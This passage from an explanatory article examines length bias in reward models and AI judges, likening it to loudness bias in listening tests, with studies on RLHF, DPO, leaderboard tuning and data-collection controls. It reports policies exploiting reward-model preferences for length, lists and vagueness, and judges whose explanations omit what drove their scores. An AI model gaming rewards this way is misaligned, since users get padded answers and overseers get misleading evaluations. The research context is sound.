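Real training usually stops before it reaches this optimum, and developers limit the length of outputs. In the WebGPT experiment, answers averaged 230 tokens with the standard penalty and 120 with the stronger one.

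One WebGPT question was why adults don't roll out of bed. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. Afterwards, it wrote seven sentences, discussed medical conditions that cause movement at night, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of "choice and comfort".

### How much of the improvement came from length

Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each range. Gains within a range could not come from a shift to longer ranges. These gains made up only 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

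The 2% figure is uncertain because the old and new WebGPT answers had few lengths in common. With the stronger penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%, so most of the gain still came from writing longer answers.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when the answer has the target length $L$, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Language models, used in place of human judges, compared the resulting answers with those of the starting model. The table shows how often each alternative won.

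| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the reward model trained on preferences. The judges' own length bias could explain part of this, but probably not all. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%.

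Training for length therefore seems to have changed other properties of the answers too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive text, so the policy had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers. This would make length partly a mediator, although the experiment doesn't show whether people would have rated the answers as highly as the simulated judges did.

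### Lists, copied text and missing numbers

Reinforcement learning can also amplify a feature that shows no clear skew in the votes. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained an assistant on human preferences for helpful replies. About 8% of replies in the data were lists, with similar shares among preferred and rejected replies. With three of the five reward models they tried, about half of the assistant's replies were lists after reinforcement learning.

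Preferred summaries of Reddit posts were only slightly longer than rejected ones, but the policy's summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post. When the researchers rewarded factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out more numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

Averaging the scores of five reward models did not prevent these changes. The models differed in the random choices during training, but all of them gave high scores to the same surface features, so their agreement could make an error look like a reliable judgment.

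### The same growth in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also produces much longer answers, even though it has no separate reward model to score new answers and therefore no obvious feedback between policy and reward model.

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used two human preference datasets. Preferred replies in the HH dialogue data averaged 79.6 tokens, and rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. But policies trained with DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

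DPO has an implicit reward, which depends on how much more likely the trained policy is to write an answer than the starting model was:

$$r = \beta\,\big(\log p_{\text{trained}} - \log p_{\text{start}}\big)$$

Here $p_{\text{trained}}$ and $p_{\text{start}}$ are the probabilities that the trained policy and the starting model give to the answer.

This reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the original dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variation on answers the trained policy wrote. Because the bias appeared mainly on answers unlike those in the dataset, a developer who tested only on pairs from the dataset would have missed it.

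On the dialogue data, answers also grew early, becoming almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of a pass through the training pairs. The policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point, but answers kept getting longer with further training.

Some developers now divide the difference in this formula by the number of tokens in the answer. Each logarithm is a sum over tokens, so a longer answer can get a larger reward from the same small change in each token's probability. Dividing by length reduces this effect but does not remove differences in formatting or other features.

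### Comparing reward models with people

Reward models from 2024 still favoured longer text more than people did. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four open models trained on Skywork, a widely used preference dataset.

A language model asked to lengthen an answer might also change its tone or correct mistakes. To build the rewritten pairs described earlier, the researchers therefore had GPT-4o write an answer, lengthen it, and then shorten the longer version. They compared the two rewrites, so that GPT-4o's editing habits affected both. They used the same method for lists and other structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

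For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote decided the preference. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because the questions required specialist knowledge. The table shows how often people and reward models chose the version with more of each feature.

| Feature | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
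| Vagueness | Much lower than reward models | About 61% |
| Structure | About the same as reward models | 89.5% |
| Flattery | About 50% | Slightly lower than people |

People chose the version GPT-4o had lengthened only a third of the time, although longer answers win almost 60% of Arena votes. The difference makes sense because GPT-4o was told to change only the length, so it mostly added padding, while longer Arena answers often contain more useful information.

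Across the five features, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with the reward models' preferences, so people tended slightly to dislike the features that the reward models favoured.

The training data partly explains why reward models can favour jargon. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. Jargon in ordinary answers may accompany expertise or detail that people value, so a reward model can learn to favour the jargon itself, even though people usually reject it when the rest of the answer stays the same.

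### Teaching reward models with counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with new training pairs. They started with pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, then had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. The preferred answer stayed the same, so the reward models trained on examples in which the worse answer had the feature. They used between 500 and 1,000 of these pairs per feature, and for structure and jargon they also added some ordinary Arena examples.

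The next table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Disagreement is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the human majority made different choices.

| Feature | Change in preference for the feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
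| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The method clearly improved agreement with people on jargon and vagueness. For length, the reward models chose the longer version less often, but the improvement in agreement was too small to distinguish from chance. A model can choose longer answers about as often as people do and still choose them in pairs where people prefer the shorter one.

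The models had needed little or no correction for structure and flattery, and the counterfactual pairs may have overcorrected them, since every pair put the feature in the worse answer. Ordinary Arena examples, in which a list is sometimes useful, could have offset this, but there were only 250 of them for structure, compared with 750 counterfactual pairs, and none for flattery.

Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed almost unchanged. But the researchers did not train a policy with the corrected models, so the results don't show whether the policy's answers would have become shorter.

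### Skew without human voters

Developers increasingly create preference data with language models. One method takes two models from the same family and treats the larger model's answer as preferred, without anyone comparing the answers. According to the delta learning hypothesis, the difference in quality between the two models provides a useful training signal even if some pairs are wrong.

The difference in length can enter the data in the same way. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested five such pairs of models. The larger model's answer was longer in 87% of cases for the Gemma 2 pair and about 82% for both Qwen3 pairs, but in only 48% and 44% for the two OLMo 2 pairs. In a dataset used for comparison, where an LLM judge ranked answers from many models, the preferred answer was longer 55% of the time.

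The researchers derived how well someone could identify the preferred answer from one surface feature alone. If the larger model uses the feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller model in a share $p_r$, the accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}|p_c - p_r|$$

For example, if the larger model uses bold text in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, looking only for bold text identifies the preferred answer 75% of the time. Generating more answers from the same two models doesn't reduce this figure, but drawing on many models can, because the preferred answer won't always come from the model that uses more bold text.

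Curci and colleagues used the length-normalised version of DPO, but training on single pairs still gave poor results. A small OLMo 2 model gained an average of 4.8 percentage points on four benchmarks when trained on the judge-ranked data, but lost an average of 0.1 points when trained on single pairs. Across their wider experiments, policies trained on single pairs became better at telling preferred from rejected answers than those trained on the judge-ranked data, but improved less on benchmarks.

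Even the OLMo 2 pairs, which had almost no length bias, produced weak results. On maths problems, formatting alone could distinguish the two models' answers fairly well in one OLMo 2 pair and almost perfectly in another. Using nine models instead of two, still without a judge, improved average results for three of the four policies tested. This supports the explanation that policies were learning the models' writing habits, but the researchers did not test it directly by removing those habits.

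### Competition on a public leaderboard

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, publicly ranks language models by people's votes. Like record companies in the loudness war, developers can compete on whatever wins the comparison, even if users would not choose it in another setting.

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and cited an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. That version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison first assumed it was the model Meta had released, then added a correction after noticing that it was a different version.

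LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. In those comparisons, the model consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emojis, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

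LMArena changed its policies and tested the released version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as AINews reported. Meta described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that Meta had labelled the model experimental and that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions.

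The drop in rank doesn't show how much of the advantage came from length and formatting, because the two versions may have differed in other ways. LMArena's predecessor had already published a method for adjusting rankings for these features (LMSYS, 2024).

A developer can also benefit by testing many versions and publishing only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Suppose 27 variants are equally good, but random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest scorer will, on average, appear about 20 points better than it is. If the variants also differ in style, choosing the highest scorer favours whichever style wins votes.

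Access to Arena data helps too. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may reflect better answers to the kinds of questions Arena users ask. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

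### Are answers getting longer?

No published measurement seems to show whether leading models' answers grew longer or shorter through 2026. Arena's public records include the number of tokens in each answer, but the release analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) ends in August 2024.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduced a test of unnecessary length and a leaderboard that tracks it over time. Excess length varied about tenfold among 76 models. Models from the same period can therefore differ greatly, but a single comparison can't establish a trend.

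Some evidence points to shorter answers among OpenAI's 2025 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) reports a median first response of 1,432 characters for GPT-4.1 and 602 for o3. For the later GPT-5, the median ranged from 184 to 385 characters, depending on how much reasoning the researchers requested. Multiple-choice questions need little explanation, though, so these figures may not reflect the length of answers to open-ended requests.

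## Whether length bias and loudness bias are the same phenomenon

Louder recordings and longer answers both tend to win comparisons, but the reasons may differ. On one view, both biases come from the same shortcut, in which the judge uses an obvious property in place of quality. On another, they differ because extra words, unlike extra volume, can add information. A compromise is that length resembles loudness only when the extra words are padding, which adds no information.

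Whether the two biases are the same affects how to collect preference data. If they are, experimenters could match the lengths of responses as routinely as audio engineers match loudness. If they aren't, matching lengths can remove real differences in quality.

### Comparing volume with length

| Question | Playback level | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Can it change while the content stays the same? | Yes, almost exactly | Only approximately |
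| Can the user undo it? | Yes, with the volume control | Only by skimming or editing |
| Can it be part of quality? | Rarely | Often |
| Does the preference survive when content differs? | Perhaps weakly | It depends on the judge |

An engineer can turn a recording down and back up again without changing anything else, but text has no equivalent operation. An editor who shortens an answer has to choose which words to delete, and each deletion can change the meaning, tone or clarity.

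Padding is harder to correct than loudness, which a listener can turn down in a second. A reader has to at least skim padding to recognize it, and it also takes time to ask a chatbot for a shorter version, which may leave out something important.

The playback volume of a song doesn't affect how well the band plays it, though volume can matter in a finished product, as when a station announcement is too quiet to understand. Length is often part of the task, for example when a user asks for a 100-word summary. Bu, Huo and colleagues argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that earlier corrections for length bias made reward models less accurate because they ignored length's legitimate influence on preferences.

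There is limited evidence on whether these preferences persist when the content also differs. Maempel and Gawlik found that audio processing had little effect on listeners' choices when the radio programmes were different too. For text, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, averaging 184 words, a correct answer, averaging 171, and a wordier version of the correct answer, averaging 477.

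A reward model unaffected by length would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was its ordinary length or wordier. None of the five models did. An older model did no better than chance at ordinary lengths but usually chose the correct answer when it was wordier. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

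One of the newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still tended to score longer answers higher on a broader test set, with a correlation of 0.27. A model can show both patterns if longer answers are often better in general but extra words add little to a maths solution. This favours the view that length and loudness differ, although the model might also have a length bias that appears only on open-ended questions.

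### How each property affects the vote

When listeners compare two recordings, the quality and playback level of each recording both affect their votes. Playback level depends on the equipment and the volume setting, not on the recording's quality, so matching the levels removes the effect of loudness without removing the effect of quality.

Length can affect the vote in more ways than loudness can. The request determines how much content a good answer needs, and more content usually takes more words. The content affects the vote directly, but the reader may also treat length as a sign of effort. A writer's habits can also make an answer longer without adding content.

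Of the two passport answers described earlier, one lists all four documents and the other lists only two. An editor can match their lengths by cutting documents from the complete answer, but this removes the difference in quality. The editor can also lengthen the incomplete answer, but only by adding padding or new information. Both edits change the answer itself, whereas turning down the volume of a recording leaves its content the same.

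*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) describes a similar structure for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual account, a prompt leads to a response, which leads to a reward. Kim and colleagues add content and length as factors between the prompt and the response. Each can influence the other, and both shape the response that the reward model scores.

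*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as spurious if it provides no further information about the true reward once the prompt and the response's other measured features are known. By this definition, playback gain is usually spurious, but length often isn't, because it can be a mediator for several kinds of quality at once.

The definition also depends on the data. Length could be spurious in a set of padded answers and relevant in a set where some answers are more complete. Like Xu and colleagues, Lamparth and colleagues conclude that preference data alone can't settle the question.

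### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) draws a similar distinction in text classification, between features that are irrelevant to the correct label and features that are necessary but not sufficient to determine it. The director's name in a film review is irrelevant, because replacing "Spielberg" with another name doesn't change whether the review is positive. The word "not" is often necessary, because deleting it can reverse a sentence's meaning, but it isn't sufficient, because its effect depends on the other words.

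Two probabilities describe how a feature relates to a label. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change the example's label to this one. A director's name has a low probability of both, while the word "not" can have a high probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency.

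Playback gain is irrelevant to quality, just as a director's name is irrelevant to the sentiment of a film review. Length is also irrelevant when the extra words are padding, but when an answer has to be long to be complete, length affects quality much as the word "not" affects sentiment. Joshi and colleagues point out that both kinds of connection often occur together, which seems likely for length.

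Whether a feature is irrelevant or necessary affects which corrections work. If a feature is irrelevant, balancing the training data so that it no longer predicts the label should make a model equally accurate with and without it. In experiments on classifying whether one sentence followed from another, balancing did not achieve this for necessary features. Removing a necessary feature from the model's internal representation significantly reduced accuracy. Applying these results to length in preference data is an analogy, because the task was different.

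Length bias is also harder to measure. To test whether a judgment relies on an irrelevant feature, a researcher can change that feature and check whether the judgment stays the same. But changing a necessary feature, such as length, should sometimes change the judgment. If a vote flips after someone shortens an answer, that doesn't prove length bias, because the shorter answer may be worse.

Results can also depend on how researchers build the test. Joshi and colleagues tested one model on pairs of sentences that shared most of their words, although neither followed from the other. The model was correct on 56.2% of the pairs in a set designed for the test, but on 93.6% of similar pairs from an ordinary dataset. The designed set also required more knowledge of grammar, so reliance on shared words does not fully explain the lower score. Tests of length bias have the same problem when a rewrite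 changes more than length.

### Is padding more like compression?

Playback gain doesn't change the recording, so its closest counterpart in text may be larger type or wider line spacing, which make an answer take up more of the page without changing a word. Padding an answer to make it longer is more like compressing a recording's dynamic range to make it louder, because both change the item itself.

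Compression can help a listener in a noisy car, and repeating a point can help a reader who missed it the first time, so whether either change counts as damage depends partly on the user.

The parallel is weaker when researchers try to measure the damage. An engineer can compare a compressed song with the original at equal loudness, as Croghan did. Researchers can't test a padded answer this way, because removing the extra length would also remove the padding. If they compare the padded answer with the original, the result will combine the appeal of the length with any annoyance at the padding.

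Compression can also permanently damage a recording, while an editor can delete padding from a text. But the reader, or the reward model, has to recognise the padding first.

### Testing level, duration and wording separately

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), the speech audit that found a preference for louder clips, also varied duration, repetition and wording. It tested six AI judges that listen to speech. Five of them (SpeechJudge-GRM, UniSRM, SQ-LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) could compare two clips, and the sixth could only score one clip at a time.

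For the loudness test, the researchers used speech synthesisers to read 80 sentences and set every clip to −30 LUFS. They then made copies that were 3 or 6 dB louder or quieter, with no other change.

The wording test used 149 pairs of sentences, each made up of a sentence from Wikipedia and a person's simplified version with the same intended meaning. One simplified sentence is "Perth is used for other settlements worldwide", and the original has more than twice as many words. The same synthesised voice read both sentences in a pair.

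Two further versions separated duration from wording. In one, the researchers added silence to the concise clip until it lasted as long as the wordier one. In the other, they repeated the concise speech.

Each judge compared the clips in both orders. The table shows the average preference for the changed clip, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so 0.5 means no preference. The human listeners did not compare the clips with added silence or repetition.

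| Changed clip | Compared with | People | Judges' average | Range across judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 dB louder | Original level | 0.612 | 0.578 | 0.54–0.62 |
| Silence added | Concise clip | – | 0.41 | 0.08–0.53 |
| Speech repeated | Concise clip | – | 0.46 | 0.36–0.52 |
| Richer wording | Concise clip | 0.547 | 0.71 | 0.57–0.85 |
| Richer wording | Concise clip with silence | – | 0.70 | 0.54–0.95 |

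People preferred the louder clip (95% confidence interval 0.548 to 0.671). Across the whole study, about a third of judgments were ties. If ties were equally common in the loudness test, the louder clip won about two-thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties.

All five judges also significantly preferred the clip that was 6 dB louder. The effect was much smaller at 3 dB, where their average preference for the louder clip was 0.513. Assuming a constant advantage per decibel in the Bradley–Terry model, the 6 dB result would predict about 0.54. If people respond in the same way, small level mismatches bias votes less than a constant advantage per decibel would suggest.

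Longer duration had no similar effect. Padding the concise clip with silence or repetition did not make it win on average. One judge, UniSRM, strongly penalized the added silence and accounts for most of the low average, but none of the other four significantly preferred the padded clip. This is evidence against length and loudness being the same shortcut, at least if length means duration.

The result also complicates the view that only padding resembles loudness. Silence and repetition are the purest forms of padding, yet the judges did not prefer them. They preferred richer wording, even when both clips lasted equally long. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' idea that judges respond to information mass rather than to length alone. But the two sentences in each pair had the same intended meaning, so the judges may have been rewarding varied wording that added little information.

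People's preference for the richer wording was indistinguishable from chance, with an interval of 0.464 to 0.627. This supports the view that the judges gave wording too much weight. However, the interval includes 0.612, so the study can't show that people respond less to wording than to loudness. It also includes 0.570, the lowest result from any judge.

### Instructions, single-clip scores and explanations

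The researchers also told Gemini 3.1 Pro not to let response length influence its evaluation. Its preference for the richer wording barely changed, from 0.701 to 0.695. The model had shown no preference for clips lengthened with silence, so the instruction may have failed because length itself wasn't driving its choices.

The effects were weaker when judges scored each clip separately. At 6 dB above the original level, UniSRM's scores rose by only 0.09 on a five-point scale. SQ-LLM gave identical scores to the louder and original clips, although it preferred the louder one in direct comparison (0.591). The two Gemini models' scores did not change significantly. The judge that could only score single clips penalised quieter speech but did not reward louder speech.

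Weaker effects don't prove that single-clip scores are fairer. SQ-LLM gives whole-number scores, so a small preference may never change a clip's score. UniSRM's scores also hardly changed when the researchers added a second of silence at each end of a clip, but in direct comparison the judge almost always rejected the version with silence.

The judges' explanations rarely mentioned what had influenced their judgments. Although UniSRM had a loudness bias, its explanations in the loudness test never used words such as "loud" or "volume", and fewer than 1% mentioned amplitude, decibels or level. They usually discussed naturalness and prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech.

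The audit also tested recordings of people saying the same sentences in different moods. Listeners strongly preferred neutral speech to sad speech, giving the sad version a score of 0.217. The judges shared this preference less strongly, giving it 0.403. Happy speech scored 0.407 with listeners and 0.531 with the judges, so only the judges leaned toward it over neutral speech. Emotion, like length, can be part of quality, since a cheerful voice may suit an advertisement but not a funeral announcement.

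The human results come from only 15 listeners, and the loudness result is based on just 12 pairs and 88 judgments. All the speech was in English, and the loudness and wording tests used synthesised voices. The reference level of −30 LUFS was fairly quiet, and raising it by 6 dB brought it close to the European broadcast target of −23 LUFS. Listeners might have shown less preference for the louder copy if the original had been louder. The study included no music or written answers, so its results don't allow a direct comparison between loudness bias and length bias in text.

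### Isolating length by rewriting answers

Text researchers try to isolate length by asking a language model to make an answer longer or shorter and change nothing else. They then compare the reward model's scores before and after. But language models also tidy the text as they rewrite it.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used film reviews to demonstrate the problem. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which would suggest that the reward model disliked opening vowels. But when GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so the typos had caused the difference.

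RATE, short for "rewrite-based attribute treatment estimators", therefore compares the rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite. For an answer $y$ that starts out short, the effect of length on the reward $R$ is

$$\delta = R(\text{longer}(y)) - R(\text{shorter}(\text{longer}(y)))$$

GPT-4o shortens an answer that starts out long, then lengthens it again. The researchers average the differences between the two rewrites' scores over many answers. GPT-4o's tidying affects both scores, so it tends to cancel out.

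In one example, a casually written answer about the history of shooter games had a reward of 0.117, and GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155. Comparing these two scores gives a length effect of 0.038. RATE instead compares the longer version with GPT-4o's shortened rewrite of it, which scored 0.147, and so estimates the length effect at just 0.007. Most of the 0.038 increase came from other changes in the first rewrite.

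The method assumes that the rewriter's accidental changes don't depend on whether it is lengthening or shortening, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of everything else. Both assumptions are plausible for typos, which GPT-4o fixes either way.

The first assumption is doubtful for the information in an answer. A rewriter that lengthens an answer may add examples or explanations, and one that shortens it may delete them. These changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, so RATE can't cancel them. It measures the effect of length together with the effect of whatever the rewriter adds, whereas a volume control changes loudness without adding content. Reber and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that changing the rewriter's instructions changes the property that the rewrites measure.

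The researchers checked RATE with a classifier that detects whether a film review is positive, so length should have had little effect on its scores. They selected reviews so that positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. As this correlation grew, the estimated effect of length rose when they simply compared long and short reviews and became more negative when they used single rewrites, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

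On real reward models, simple comparisons estimated a much larger effect of length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues concluded that the apparent length bias may be mainly an artifact of the simpler method. This favours the view that length bias and loudness bias differ, because the longer answers apparently scored higher mostly for reasons other than length.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used RATE, and their reward models still scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time. The two findings are compatible, partly because they concern different reward models. They also measure different things, namely how often longer answers score higher and how much length changes the score on average. A model can score most longer answers higher by so little that the average effect is small.

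### How often a change in length reverses the choice

Kim and colleagues asked how often a reward model would change its choice if only length changed. They selected pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, then had GPT-4o mini produce versions with the same meaning but a different length by adding or deleting filler, repeating or removing redundant sentences, and paraphrasing. A separate classifier checked that the meaning hadn't changed.

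Suppose the reward model prefers a long answer, A, to a short one, B. The researchers compared B with shortened versions of A, and A with lengthened versions of B. They counted the pair as biased if more than half of these comparisons reversed the original choice. By this measure, 47.43% of 49,861 pairs were biased. The figure doesn't apply to preference data in general, because the researchers chose pairs whose longer answer was preferred.

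Reversals caused by padding are also stronger evidence of bias than those caused by shortening. If padding B makes it beat A, length or some other effect of the rewrite has probably misled the reward model, whereas shortening A may make it lose because the edit removed something useful that the classifier missed. Kim and colleagues compared originals with single rewrites, so GPT-4o mini's tidying could have caused some reversals. When two answers have nearly equal scores, almost any edit can reverse the choice. Rewrites that left length unchanged would give a baseline for such reversals.

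Their rules for diagnosing bias also do not allow for a legitimate preference for brevity. If two answers have equally good content, the rules count a preference for the longer one as length bias and a preference for the shorter one as implausible. But getting the same information from fewer words is a good reason to prefer the shorter answer.

Kim and colleagues then retrained a reward model on pairs that separated content from length. On Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, its agreement with people rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, about the level of chance. Its average accuracy on RewardBench, a general test, was also near chance, at 50.6%. The model seems to have stopped relying on length without becoming much better at recognising quality.

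Even so, a policy trained with this reward model wrote answers that were 45% shorter than those from a policy trained with the original one, and it won slightly more of its comparisons with another chatbot (32.6% instead of 28.5%). Much of the extra length had therefore done little to help answers win these comparisons. This supports the view that padding is the part of length that resembles loudness.

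### When people notice the padding

People seem to respond differently to padding and loudness. Listeners in the speech audit favoured the louder clip, but most people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study rejected the answers that GPT-4o had lengthened. However, that study's published agreement rate implies that all three annotators agreed on only about one in six of the length pairs that had a clear majority.

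One possible explanation is that readers recognise padding more easily than listeners recognise extra gain. A reader can see that a sentence repeats the previous one, but a listener can't tell from a louder copy that someone turned up the volume.

Padding may sway raters more when it looks like useful content. In Yang and colleagues' study, lawyers often chose the weaker document once it was longer. That resembles loudness bias only if the added text contained little useful analysis. Someone would have to check the text to find out, which isn't necessary in a loudness test.

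## Controls that can be applied while comparisons are collected

Most controls used in listening tests have a counterpart for text. A listening test usually ends with a ranking, but text preference data are often also used to train a reward model, which will score answers of any length, including lengths that no annotator saw. A control can therefore produce a fair ranking and still leave the reward model with a length bias.

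| In listening tests | Counterpart for text | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a gain | Rewrite answers to equal length | No, because rewriting changes the content |
| Compare at equal loudness | Set a length budget, or keep only pairs of similar length | Partly |
| Vary the level at random | Vary the length at random | Partly: it helps a ranking more than a reward model |
| Present both orders | Present both orders | Fully |
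| Offer a tie | Offer a tie | Fully for people, but LLM judges may rarely use it |
| Instruct listeners | Instruct annotators | Partly |
| Include hidden references and anchors | Include catch pairs with a known right answer | Partly |
| Rate several qualities separately | Rate verbosity separately | Fully, but the other ratings can still be biased |
| Let listeners set the volume | Let readers choose the length | Partly, and it appears untested |

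### Matching length

The simplest way to match length is to ask every model for the same length, such as 150 words. For music, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, asks each generator for a track of about three minutes, or the closest length it supports, according to its *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*.

A single length budget can't suit every request, since 150 words is too many for naming a capital city and too few for drafting a contract. A loose budget also allows length to bias preferences, as it did in OpenAI's study of Reddit summaries.

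Editing two finished answers to the same length is the closest equivalent to adjusting the gain to match the loudness of two recordings, but annotators would then be judging the editor's choices as well as the models' writing.

A developer can instead collect pairs as usual and keep only those of similar length. Suppose the answers differ by no more than 10% in 250 of 1,000 pairs. The standard error, which measures the typical random error in a win rate, depends on the square root of the number of votes. With one vote per pair and an even contest, keeping a quarter of the pairs doubles it:

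$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 1.6\%, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{250}} \approx 3.2\%$$

The developer would have to collect 4,000 pairs to get back to 1.6%. Even without extra pairs, selection reduces the total error if length bias would otherwise shift the win rate by more than about 2.7 percentage points. The shift on Arena could be larger, since the longer answer wins there almost 60% of the time, though some of those wins reflect better content.

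The remaining prompts may also be unrepresentative. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 prompts ask for a fact and 700 ask for an explanation. Two models' answers are probably similar in length more often when the prompt asks for a fact, so the filter might keep 150 factual pairs and 100 explanations. The share of factual prompts would then rise from 30% to 60%. Giving the explanations more weight restores the original mix, but the standard error is then about 2.3 times what it was with all 1,000 pairs. Weighting also can't recover the explanations that the filter removed, which may include many where one answer was more complete.

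*SpeechJudge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of selection to control for intelligibility. The researchers asked people which of two synthesised clips sounded more natural, and noticed that a large difference in intelligibility could decide the vote. They therefore kept only pairs whose word error rates (a measure of the mistakes speech recognition software makes when transcribing a clip) differed by less than 12 percentage points. This reduced the data from 79,000 pairs to 44,000, enough to raise a standard error by about a third. The software also has more trouble with expressive speech, such as whispering, so the filter may have removed some expressive pairs even though people could understand both clips.

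Matching the lengths of the two answers in every pair also means that the votes provide no evidence about how length should affect a reward model's score. A model trained on those votes could fit all of them and still score answers too highly for being long once the policy starts writing long answers. A listening test doesn't have this problem if it is only used to rank the items it compared.

### Varying length at random

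Developers can vary answer length at random, much as experimenters vary loudness in level roving, so that the reward model is trained on a range of lengths. For example, they could ask each model for 100, 200 or 400 words, choosing the length at random for every answer. Neither model would then write longer answers on average, so length would give neither an advantage in the ranking. An analyst could also estimate how strongly length affects the votes, although the estimate would include the value of any extra detail in the longer answers.

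If annotators favour longer answers, those answers will win more often, and a standard reward model will learn that pattern. To prevent this, the developer has to account for length during training or balance the votes so that shorter answers win as often as longer ones.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, balance the data after the votes are in. They separate pairs in which the preferred answer was shorter from all the others, then sample from both groups. If the preferred answer was at least as long as the other in a share $f$ of the original pairs, its share of the sample becomes

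$$\sigma\left(\frac{2f-1}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. With $f = 60\%$ and $\tau = 1$, the share falls to 55%. A higher temperature brings it closer to 50%, but a temperature below about 0.5 would make the imbalance worse.

### Both orders

Presenting each pair in both orders can be used in full here, because it changes neither answer. It matters for individual training labels even when order has little effect on the overall result. *M5-TTS* (2026) used a reward model trained on about 100,000 human-labelled pairs to compare two speech synthesisers on 311 pairs of clips. One system won 84.9% of the pairs in one order and 86.5% in the other. Swapping the order changed the verdict on 23 pairs (7.4%), in favour of one system 14 times and the other nine times. These changes largely cancel out in a ranking, but in training data each would be a label that depended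 on the order. A developer could discard those pairs or mark them as ties.

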